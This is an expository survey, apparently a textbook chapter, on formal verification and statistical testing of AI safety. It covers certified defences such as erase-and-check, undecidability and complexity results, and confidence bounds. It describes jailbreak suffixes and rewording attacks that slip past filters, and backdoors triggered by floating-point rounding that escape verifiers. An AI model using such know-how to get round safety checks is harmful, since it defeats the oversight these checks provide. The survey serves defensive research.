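Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the lower bound on p would be about 0.99993 and the radius about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A million copies would raise the radius only to about 2.2. More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. For the best classifier at a radius of 3, these figures were 12% and 44%.

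The method's main advantage is that the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to networks far too large for a verifier. But the proof covers only the smoothed classifier. If a developer deploys the base classifier alone, a tiny change to the input could still change its label.

Once deployed, the software must estimate the majority again for each prediction. With 100 copies, this took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the true majority, but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the software often abstains. As with refusals, abstaining is safe only if the application can manage without an answer.

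A developer can certify a new image by running the procedure on it, but the certificate again shows only that nearby images get the same label. If the base classifier consistently misclassifies an unfamiliar object as a cat, even with noise added, the wrong label gets a large certified radius.

### Erase-and-check

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, because words aren't numbers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead randomly removes parts of the user's text and combines the results from many shortened versions. The guarantee covers only attacks that change a limited number of tokens.

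Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, developed a method that needs no random sampling. It defends against jailbreaks in which an attacker appends gibberish to a harmful request. Earlier researchers had shown that a 20-token suffix could get GPT-3.5 to comply with up to 84% of harmful requests.

Erase-and-check uses a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or safe before the language model answers it. The software runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens, a maximum the developer chooses. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the software rejects the prompt.

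If an attacker adds a suffix α of at most d tokens to a harmful request P, one of the shortened versions is exactly P. If the filter flags P on its own, the software therefore rejects P + α, whatever α contains. For a filter that makes random errors, the theorem becomes

Pr[software rejects P + α] ≥ Pr[filter flags P]

for every suffix of up to d tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of exactly 20 tokens, and 21 checks are enough to cover all of them.

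The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker can insert tokens elsewhere. If the added tokens form a single block, the software must check the prompt with each possible block of up to d tokens erased. If they can be scattered through the prompt, it must check every possible combination of erased tokens, up to d at a time. For an attacked prompt of 50 tokens and d = 20, that means 811 checks for a block and about 110 trillion for scattered tokens. Even with a small, fast filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt to handle up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six. Checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught more than 90% of one attack's suffixes, but it provides no guarantee.

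More checks also mean more false alarms, since the filter rejects a prompt if it flags any version. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe texts and its errors were independent, it would reject about 56% of safe prompts over 811 checks. Erasing words can also change the meaning. Without "avoid", "How do I avoid committing tax fraud?" looks like a request for help with fraud. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training a small classifier, DistilBERT, on shortened versions of safe prompts. With blocks of up to 30 tokens, it still accepted 98.3% of safe test prompts.

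### The filter's accuracy on clean prompts

The guarantee is only as good as the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. When Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, so the certified detection rate was 92%. The other 8% would get past the filter even without an added suffix. DistilBERT flagged all 120 of its test requests, but these came from the same collection as its training examples, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would detect harmful requests on other subjects or in other styles.

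Erase-and-check therefore gives a strong guarantee about one kind of unfamiliar input, a new suffix added to a harmful request that the filter recognises, but it guarantees nothing about requests that the filter fails to recognise. An attacker can also reword the request instead of adding to it, for example by asking the model to play a character. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, notes that the theorem does not apply when no shortened version matches a clean harmful prompt.

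## Whether every input can be checked in principle

The guarantees described so far cover a limited set of inputs, or constraints that software can check from the output alone. An ideal safety checker would do more. Given any AI system and any constraint, it would always determine correctly whether the system satisfies the constraint on every input. There is a well-known argument that nobody can build such a checker:

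1. An AI system can compute anything that a computer program can.
2. Safety is a non-trivial property of the system's input-output behaviour.
3. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide such a property correctly for every program.
4. Therefore, no general safety checker exists.

The conclusion follows from the premises. How much it matters to a developer depends on whether the first premise describes real systems and whether the developer needs a checker that works for every program.

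### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, such as never outputting a private address. It does not cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines, which software can check by counting. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will halt on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D halts exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H is wrong about D.

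Now suppose S is a perfect checker for the constraint "never output a private address". To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, a programmer could write a new program N that does the following on any input:

1. It runs M on w without displaying anything.
2. If M finishes, it prints a private address.

Suppose a program S could always decide whether a network satisfies a safety constraint, even for networks that can simulate any program. Given a program M and an input w, we can build a network N that simulates M on w and prints a forbidden output only if M halts. If M halts on w, N violates the constraint. If M runs forever, N never prints anything and satisfies it. Running S on N would therefore determine whether M halts on w. No program can do this for every M and w, so S cannot exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property of behaviour.

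The difficulty is only in confirming safety. If a program can violate the constraint, a tester who runs it on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually see a violation, provided that software can recognise one. But when the program is safe, the search never ends, and the tester can never rule out a failure on the next input.

### Arbitrary programs and programs built to be checked

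Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows a sound checker that sometimes returns "unknown", or a proof about one particular program. For example, a program that can only choose among 50 approved replies is easy to prove safe.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, base their reply to the impossibility argument on this point. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system meets a constraint. They propose starting with a finite set of components that provably meet it and combining them only through operations that preserve the property. This produces an unlimited number of systems that are safe by construction.

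Melo and colleagues' simplest example takes a model that always halts and replaces any output that a judge rejects with a fixed output that the judge accepts. This generalizes the output checks described earlier and has the same strengths and weaknesses. The judge must also be a program that always halts, and they acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty in practice.

### Fixed windows, tools and memory

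The first premise is false for a language model with a fixed context window and a limit on response length, because it has only finitely many inputs and responses. The question is therefore decidable, since a checker could in principle try every case, although there are far too many to try in practice. Melo and colleagues make the same point about networks with L-bit inputs, which have 2ᴸ possible cases, and suggest 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable number. But 80 bits are too few to specify even five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

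Tools and external memory can make the first premise true again. An agent is a system in which software runs a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools such as a web browser or a file store. If the agent can save notes and read them later, the context window no longer limits how much information it can use. With unlimited memory and time, it might be Turing-complete, meaning that it could carry out any computation by following a program one instruction at a time. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) asserts that transformers with the standard form of attention have this ability.

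Melo and colleagues point out that an agent may never halt even if the model inside it always does. A judge that approves each of the model's outputs may miss a violation that arises only from the whole sequence. They recommend limiting the total number of steps, which makes the question decidable again. However, everything the agent reads through its tools is also an input, so a checker would have to consider every web page the agent might read.

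They also suggest an objective that subtracts a growing penalty for running time, so that continuing eventually becomes worse than stopping. This guarantees halting only if the system maximises that objective, which is uncertain for a trained network. A counter outside the model avoids this uncertainty because it does not depend on what the model has learned.

Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking even an agent is a finite system. But a one-megabyte file store can be in about 2^8,000,000 states, so knowing that a question about such a system is decidable is of little practical use without knowing how long it would take to answer.

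### NP-completeness for ReLU networks

Complexity theory classifies decidable problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. The standard example is finding true or false values for n variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions. A given choice of values is easy to check, but there are 2ⁿ possible choices, and every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases.

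Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple constraints on ReLU networks is NP-complete. A small example shows how a puzzle can become a verification query. Suppose the conditions are "a or b is true" and "a or b is false", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let a network with inputs a and b between 0 and 1 compute

y = min(1, a + b) + min(1, (1 − a) + (1 − b)) − min(a, 1 − a) − min(b, 1 − b)

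A ReLU can produce each of these terms. For instance, min(1, a + b) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and min(a, 1 − a) equals a − ReLU(2a − 1). Each of the first two terms reaches its maximum of 1 only if its condition is met, and the last two lower the total unless a and b are each exactly 0 or 1. The output therefore reaches 2 only at a solution, such as a = 1 and b = 0. To check the constraint "y < 2", a verifier has to solve the puzzle. A verifier that could settle every such query quickly could also solve every large puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists doubt any method can do.

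### Results for transformers

Researchers have addressed transformer verification only "sparingly" so far, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). Theorists usually study whether a transformer accepts any input at all, which is the safety question if "accept" means that the input causes a violation.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether there is any input that a given encoder accepts. The encoders it studies accept or reject a sequence instead of generating text. The problem is undecidable for encoders that take inputs of any length and use arithmetic whose precision can grow with the input. Limiting the input to n tokens makes it decidable. It is then NP-complete if the running time is measured against n. If the running time is measured against the number of digits needed to write n, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete,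 a much harder class, because a limit of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write but allows a million tokens. If the encoder uses a fixed number of bits for every value, as real hardware does, the problem is decidable even without a length limit, but it can still be extremely hard.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a stronger hardness result for unique-hard-attention transformers, a simplified design in which each position in the text takes information only from the position with the highest score, instead of from a weighted mixture of many. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs.

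The proof relies on the ability of small transformers to check very long patterns. One example transformer accepts only texts that count in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a letter after each number. At each separator, attention finds the previous separator, and the network checks that the number has gone up by one. With n binary digits, an accepted text must contain 2ⁿ numbers. The network can also compare each letter with the one that followed the same number in the previous round of counting, so it can check, round by round, a written record of a computer with 2ⁿ memory cells. Such a computer can count to 2^(2ⁿ), so the shortest accepted text can be at least that long.

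| System | Inputs | Difficulty | Worst-case running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | One region | NP-complete | Exponential for every known method |
| Transformer encoder | Up to n tokens, measured against n | NP-complete | Exponential for every known method |
| Transformer encoder | Up to n tokens, measured against the digits of n | NEXPTIME-complete | Doubly exponential for known methods |
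| Transformer encoder, fixed number of bits per value | Any length | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Certainly more than polynomial |
| Unique-hard-attention transformer | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Doubly exponential, under standard assumptions |
| Transformer encoder, growing precision | Any length | Undecidable | No method always finishes with the right answer |

Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ, and doubly exponential time like 2^(2ⁿ). For n = 10, these are 1,000, about 1,000 and about 10³⁰⁸. For n = 20, the first two are 8,000 and about a million, and the third has more than 300,000 digits. NP-complete problems are assumed, but not proven, to have no polynomial-time method, while NEXPTIME-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems are proven to have none.

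### Hard problems with easy cases

These results describe how difficulty grows in the worst cases, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to verify. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, yet in 2025 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within two minutes per query. Undecidability does not arise for a single system, because either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer, although nobody may know which.

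The EXPSPACE result is especially remote from deployed models because it depends on enormous inputs. With n = 5, the shortest accepted text has more than four billion tokens, over 4,000 times the maximum input of GPT-6 Astra. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that transformers unable to encode such large counters may be easier to verify, and they prove a lower upper bound on the difficulty of verifying some restricted designs. They leave open how compactly ordinary fixed-precision transformers can describe such patterns.

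None of this shows that trained language models are easy to verify. Verifiers failed to resolve more than a third of the queries on vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, and no theorem suggests that training on text makes a network easier to analyse. A malicious developer could also deliberately build a network that is hard to verify.

### From complexity results to claims about alignment

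Several recent papers draw much broader conclusions about alignment, which usually means making AI systems act as people intend. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful models will behave unpredictably. Undecidability alone does not imply this. For example, a program that only prints "hello" is predictable even if it is written in a Turing-complete language, as ordinary programming languages are.

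*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims to give five independent proofs that alignment is impossible, and claims that under general conditions the proofs still apply when a small margin of error is allowed. The second claim cannot hold in general if that margin is a failure probability under a distribution that testers can sample, because random tests can bound that probability no matter how hard it is to find every failure.

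*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) presents the complexity results as one of several arguments, alongside the limits of monitoring and of training on imperfect objectives. Großmann states that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but he argues that worst cases are the right standard for general guarantees. That standard is right for a procedure that must certify every possible model. A developer who needs a guarantee for one model, and can choose how to build it, has an easier task. The complexity results therefore support his doubts about a universal certification procedure, but they do not establish that alignment is "not solvable".

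In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most ambitious argument, concluding that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly general system infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. For unlimited inputs he relies on Rice's theorem, though he concedes that the question is decidable for any fixed finite system. Against Melo and colleagues, he argues that a guarantee must hold for every finite configuration a self-modifying system might reach. Here he uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no procedure can list all the statements of a standard logical language that are true in every finite structure. Both theorems concern procedures that must handle every case, so they leave open whether a particular constraint can be proven for a particular design.

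His claim about running time is also too strong. He writes that, under the standard complexity assumption that P ≠ PSPACE, some fixed systems have no verification method faster than exponential. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods. A method that runs in n^(log n) time, which is slower than polynomial but faster than exponential, could still exist.

Gumbau Mezquita's second main conclusion is that safety can be certified to persist only in systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. His theorem shows that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can always decide whether a program's safety status will stay the same. He infers that this remains undecidable even if the current program is known to be safe, but his own example contradicts this. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and every modified program answers no input except possibly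 0. No modified program is safe, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict that the next will not be. A system could also keep changing forever and stay safe if a fixed filter checked its outputs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such restrictions avoid the theorem, though they somewhat limit self-improvement.

He also argues that a second AI system cannot solve the problem, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises and so equally unverifiable. But checking a result can be much simpler than producing it. A small program can check a long formal proof that it could not have found, and he discusses such a scheme himself, in which the AI must supply a proof before it acts.

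His result about testing is correct under its assumptions. For any finite set of test inputs, there is a system that behaves well on all of them and badly on every other input, so passing a fixed list of tests proves nothing about inputs outside it. The result applies only to verifiers that use just the system's outputs, whereas the verifiers for ReLU networks also use the parameters. The construction also depends on knowing the test inputs in advance. If testers draw them at random after the system is fixed, a system that fails on a large share of inputs is very likely to fail at least one test.

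## What a proof about a network leaves out

A verifier proves a statement about equations, but the developer deploys a program that runs on particular hardware, takes inputs from people or sensors, and affects its surroundings. A correct proof can therefore mislead. The hardware may compute something slightly different from the equations, the region the proof covers may not contain the sentences it is meant to represent, and outputs that satisfy the constraint may still lead to harm.

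### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. The common 64-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion), but just above that it can represent only the even ones. A computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ therefore rounds the result back to 2⁵³, so the answer to a sum can depend on its order:

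(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

A neural network computes many long sums, and graphics processors split these into parts that they add in parallel. The order of addition can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together (the batch size). On some systems it varies from one run to the next.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit such differences. Jia and Rinard trained small image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in principle. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no change within a given radius altered the label. Then they took the altered image that came closest to changing the label and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per colour value, staying within the radius.

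The attack was tested on 64 images with five versions of the code that computes the same network layers. In 82 of the 320 combinations, it found an image that the running network labelled differently, even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. It succeeded most often, on 32 of the 64 images, against a version that used a faster but less accurate shortcut.

The attackers controlled the images but not the network. They deliberately chose images at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove robust, so the results provide little evidence about images well within that limit. The looser bounds of another verifier, CROWN, gave some accidental protection, because CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the darkened digit images it was given. Jia and Rinard had to design a network specifically to fool CROWN.

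Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger radius than necessary does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because whoever designs the network may be able to magnify them.

### Backdoors triggered by hardware

*No Soundness in the Real World* extends the idea of a designed network by adding a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, usually when the input contains a secret pattern. In this paper, the condition is the hardware or software that runs the network.

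In one experiment, a classifier that read 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly was given extra units that compute a fixed sum. One of these units adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³, which gives 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ instead, it rounds away every 1 it adds and gets 0. The network classifies normally when the result is 512 and gives wrong labels when it is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 512, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic cannot reveal the wrong labels.

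Some of these backdoors worked on ordinary systems. One network's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when it ran with 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones. Another network was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor classified images in batches of ten, but 0.11% accurate when the same processor classified them one at a time.

The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including MIPVerify and β-CROWN, a forerunner of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. Every configuration missed both a backdoor triggered by number precision and the one with 512 ones. All ten detected the easiest backdoor based on the order of addition, and four detected one of medium difficulty, which the researchers attribute to luck. The backdoor with 512 ones did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, although other orders of addition would trigger it.

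According to the paper, a developer can still close this gap in a deterministic environment, where the order, precision and rounding of arithmetic operations never change. Interval bounds computed with exactly the same steps as the deployed program are sound for that program. This approach suits aircraft software that runs on one certified processor, but it is harder to apply to an online service that moves between processors and batch sizes.

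For systems whose order varies, the paper conjectures that finding the exact highest and lowest possible results is NP-hard, but a verifier doesn't need the exact values. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error in a sum of n numbers, in any order, to about (n − 1) × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values. For the sum with 512 ones, that limit is about 1,026. A verifier that added this margin to its bounds would include the answer 0 and expose the backdoor. The margin would also loosen the bounds, so the verifier would answer "unknown" more often. It covers only changes of order, not code that replaces the original multiplications with different ones, as the shortcut in Jia and Rinard's tests does.

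Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network to coarser numbers. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact result on any hardware. When Jia and Rinard wrote, few researchers had studied how to train and verify such networks.

Errors in a verifier's own code can also produce false proofs. SoundnessBench tests for these errors with networks trained to violate a constraint at known inputs that ordinary attacks rarely find. It exposed false proofs by NeuralSAT and CORA in the 2025 competition. A verifier that passes may still have bugs that these networks don't trigger, and the benchmark doesn't check whether the deployed program matches the equations.

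### Regions of numbers and groups of sentences

Proofs about text classifiers, such as those for the safeNLP benchmark, usually cover boxes of embeddings, the numbers that a language model computes from a sentence. Such a box rarely matches a set of sentences with the same meaning, a mismatch that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) call the embedding gap in *NLP verification*. Nobody can list the sentences in a box to inspect it, because the embedding function cannot be run backwards.

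Casadio and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A chatbot could use such classifiers to decide when to withhold medical advice or disclose that it is a machine.

Measurements by Casadio and colleagues show why the share of boxes that a verifier can prove, which they call verifiability, is not enough. They drew a small cube around the embedding of each sentence, extending 0.005 in every direction. The verifier ERAN proved up to 99.6% of these cubes, but a cube this small may contain only the sentence at its centre. To measure coverage, they generated new variants of the sentences and calculated the share whose embeddings were inside the boxes, which they call generalisability. Cubes ten times as wide contained up to 48% of the variants, but ERAN could prove at most 5% of these wider cubes.

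They then built boxes around the embeddings of a sentence and its rewritten variants, as safeNLP does, and rotated the axes to fit the data, which made the boxes smaller. In one test, boxes built from word changes contained 47.7% of the new variants, about as many as the wide cubes, and were much easier to verify. With Marabou, a more precise verifier, the share proven reached 66.8% for one kind of variant. Adversarial training inside the boxes raised the best result to 83.5% on medical questions, but the best result on questions about robots was 45.9%.

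The coverage figures probably overstate coverage in real use. Software generated the new variants from sentences in the same datasets, using the same general methods that the researchers used to build the boxes. Real users will phrase some questions in ways that no such program would generate.

A box can also include sentences that should get a different label. In one example, the user wants to know whether they are chatting to a human. A language model rephrased the question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer about the chatbot's identity. If both embeddings lie in a proven box, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives them the same label, which will be wrong for one of them. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and recommend reporting it alongside the other two measures.

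Casadio and colleagues asked two people to compare 290 sentences with their variants to see how often rewriting changes the meaning. The annotators judged that about 88% and 85% of the variants kept the original label, but their agreement on which ones did was poor. Casadio and colleagues also tried removing variants whose embeddings differed too much from the original's. This filter depends on the embedding function whose reliability is in doubt, and it let through far more variants than the human ratings justify.

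A developer can limit the damage by choosing which label to prove. If every proven box carries the label "asks about identity", a stray sentence inside one makes the chatbot announce unnecessarily that it is a machine, which is harmless. With the label "safe to answer", the stray sentence could be a dangerous request that the network has been proven to label as safe.

### Proving a controller together with its surroundings

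For a physical system, the developer cares less about the network's outputs than about their effects. The ACAS Xu proofs show that a network gives certain advice in certain situations, but they do not show that aircraft following this advice will stay apart. That depends on how quickly the pilots respond and how the aircraft move.

Closed-loop verification analyses a controller together with a model of the system it controls, called the plant. The software starts with a set of possible initial states, such as a range of positions and speeds. It bounds the network's outputs over that set, then uses the plant's equations to bound where the system could be one step later. It repeats this for each new set until the end of the chosen period. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for that period, provided the equations are right. The cersyve benchmark, described earlier,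 also combines a controller with a plant model, but proves safety for unlimited time.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a competition in which four tools attempted 12 closed-loop problems. One of them, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that gives advice such as "do not descend" or "climb" once a second. It uses nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The test begins with another aircraft about 130 feet below, and requires the vertical separation to stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds. The pilot follows the advice but can choose how hard to accelerate from a few permitted values. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, obtained the same results:

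| Initial descent | Pilot always picks the middle value | Pilot always picks the worst value |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proven safe | Proven safe |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proven safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 feet per second | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 feet per second | Violation found | Violation found |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with another, which no analysis of the networks alone could show. At 28.5 feet per second, no advice could have helped, because the separation would fall below 100 feet within two seconds even if the pilot immediately accelerated upwards at a third of gravity, the strongest acceleration in the model.

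The proofs are still narrower than the original problem, which requires safety under every sequence of permitted accelerations. The tools checked only two simple rules for choosing accelerations. One rule picks the "worst" value, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closer together at that step, but this may not lead to the worst outcome over ten seconds. The model also assumes that the other aircraft never climbs or descends.

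Small changes to the model can alter the result. In a pendulum-balancing problem, three tools proved the controller safe when it updated its output every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, which can only model a controller that reacts continuously, found a violation. Both results are correct, but for different systems.

Each step also adds imprecision to the computed set, which carries into the next step. In a spacecraft docking problem, simulations appeared safe, but CORA's bounds grew until they were useless. JuliaReach could prove safety only after halving the range of initial velocities, and the full problem remains unsolved. The controllers in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Training can make controllers easier to verify, as it can for networks alone. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller that steered a robot around an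 obstacle, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to cope with uncertain states.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers can write down equations for a pendulum or an aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying the same structure to AI systems in general. Their proposal has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
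- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

For a system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory machine may produce, the world model would describe what each sequence could do, the specification would limit the probability of harm, and the verifier would have to show that the system stays below that limit. The proposal therefore allows for uncertainty, as long as the world model does not understate the risk. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

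The main objection concerns the world model, which would have to describe how an unfamiliar virus interacts with the human body to predict whether the virus would harm people. Biologists cannot yet simulate this interaction in anything like the necessary detail. Predicting whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation is arguably harder, because that depends on who reads it and what they do with it. Even a perfect set of rules would need accurate data about the current state of those bodies or minds. Critics therefore expect proofs about rough approximations of the world, like those engineers already use for cars and spacecraft. For example, a proof that a Mars lander's software has no internal errors does not show that the lander will survive the landing.

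Defenders reply that this criticism targets a much more ambitious goal than theirs. A developer does not need to predict everything a DNA sequence could do to prove that a machine will never produce certain known pathogens. Other examples are a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and a chip that stops working after a set date or outside a permitted area. Such a chip could also erase its secret keys if someone tampers with it.

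This reply is convincing for constraints that someone can state precisely, but it gives up much of the original promise. A machine that blocks every pathogen on a list can still produce a dangerous sequence that isn't on it. Like the output limits described earlier, the guarantee holds for every input but covers only the harms the developer has defined.

A less exact world model could still be useful if it errs on the side of caution. An aircraft model can allow for any wind up to a certain speed instead of predicting the wind, and a proof based on it holds for every wind in that range. But a cautious model of human behaviour would have to allow for so many reactions that hardly any chatbot answer could be proved safe.

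Some proponents expect AI systems to do much of the modelling and proving. Automated proof search could reduce the effort verification takes. It would help less with the world model, because a proof cannot show that the model omits a relevant biological process. Finding such omissions takes measurements and experiments. Critics add that serious risks may arrive before AI systems can do this work.

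The proof must also describe the system in use. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs that anyone can check, but the buyer of a DNA synthesiser would also have to confirm that its circuits and software match those in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine, so they need an inspector with continuing access to the company's hardware and software.

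## Confidence bounds from random tests

Random testing needs no equations for the network or its environment. The developer draws inputs from a stated distribution, runs the finished system on them, and has a judge check each output. The results give a confidence bound on the failure probability. The method works for a model of any size, but it does not identify the inputs that make the system fail.

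### When every test passes

If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for p gives the zero-failure bound:

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n), with confidence 1 − δ

The bound is wrong only if p exceeds it and the system passed all n tests by luck, and the chance of that is less than δ. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is close to 3/n.

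| Limit on failure probability | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra tests, but lowering the upper bound on the failure probability by a factor of a thousand takes a thousand times as many. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure probability could still be almost 0.1%, which would mean about a million failures in a billion uses. The true probability may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to establish that.

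Small samples give very weak upper limits on the rate of harmful responses. Nazeri and colleagues sampled 1,000 tokens for each of several prompts and settings and found no harmful responses. The upper limits at 95% confidence still ranged from about 4%, with roughly 95 responses, to about 28%, with roughly 11.

### When some tests fail

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the bound to tests with failures. If x of n tests fail, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

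Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing x failures or fewer. With x = 0 it reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, as before. In 3,000 tests, one failure raises the 95% limit from 0.10% to 0.16%, and ten failures raise it to 0.56%. Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower limit as well, so they allow an error of δ/2 on each side.

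A developer who expects one failure can still bound the failure probability at 0.1% with 4,742 tests, but has to choose that number in advance. Suppose a team plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 4,742. A system with a failure probability of exactly 0.1% can now pass at either point, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Graded scores need a different bound. For independent scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

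true average ≤ sample average + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For 3,000 tests at 95% confidence, the added margin is 0.022, so the bound would be 2.2% even if every score were 0. That is more than twenty times the zero-failure bound. The inequality is loose here because it must hold even for the most variable scores possible. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

### What happens when an assumption fails

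All these bounds assume that the tests are independent draws from the deployment distribution, that the model does not change afterwards, and that the judge is reliable. Each assumption affects the number. Take a developer with 3,000 clean tests and a limit of 0.1%:

- **Independent draws.** If the 3,000 prompts are really 300 prompts with ten near-copies each, and the copies always pass or fail together, the developer has only 300 tests. The limit rises to 1%.
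- **Deployment distribution.** If the tests leave out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real traffic, the model could fail on all of those requests. The limit rises to about 1.1%.
- **Unchanged model.** If the developer retrains the model, the old tests alone set no limit on the new one's failure probability. The developer has to run 2,995 new tests to show 0.1% again.
- **Reliable judge.** If the judge catches 80% of violations and raises no false alarms, the rate it reports is 0.8 times the true rate. Dividing the limit by 0.8 gives 0.125%.

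Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a general formula for the judge's errors:

judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

TPR is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of acceptable responses that it flags. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. With a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 1% and a true failure rate of 0.1%, about 93% of the flagged responses are acceptable.

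The developer must also estimate the judge's error rates, usually from a small set of responses labelled by people. Feng and colleagues allow for the uncertainty in these estimates by making the test harder to pass. Suppose the developer wants to show that fewer than 25% of responses fail, and has 10,000 judged responses and 100 human labels, 25 of them violations. The judge has an estimated TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. If these rates were exact, the model would pass with a judged failure rate below about 29%. Because they are estimates, the judged rate must be below 25%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 19%. A test using only the 100 human labels would require a failure rate below about 18%, so the 10,000 judged responses add very little.

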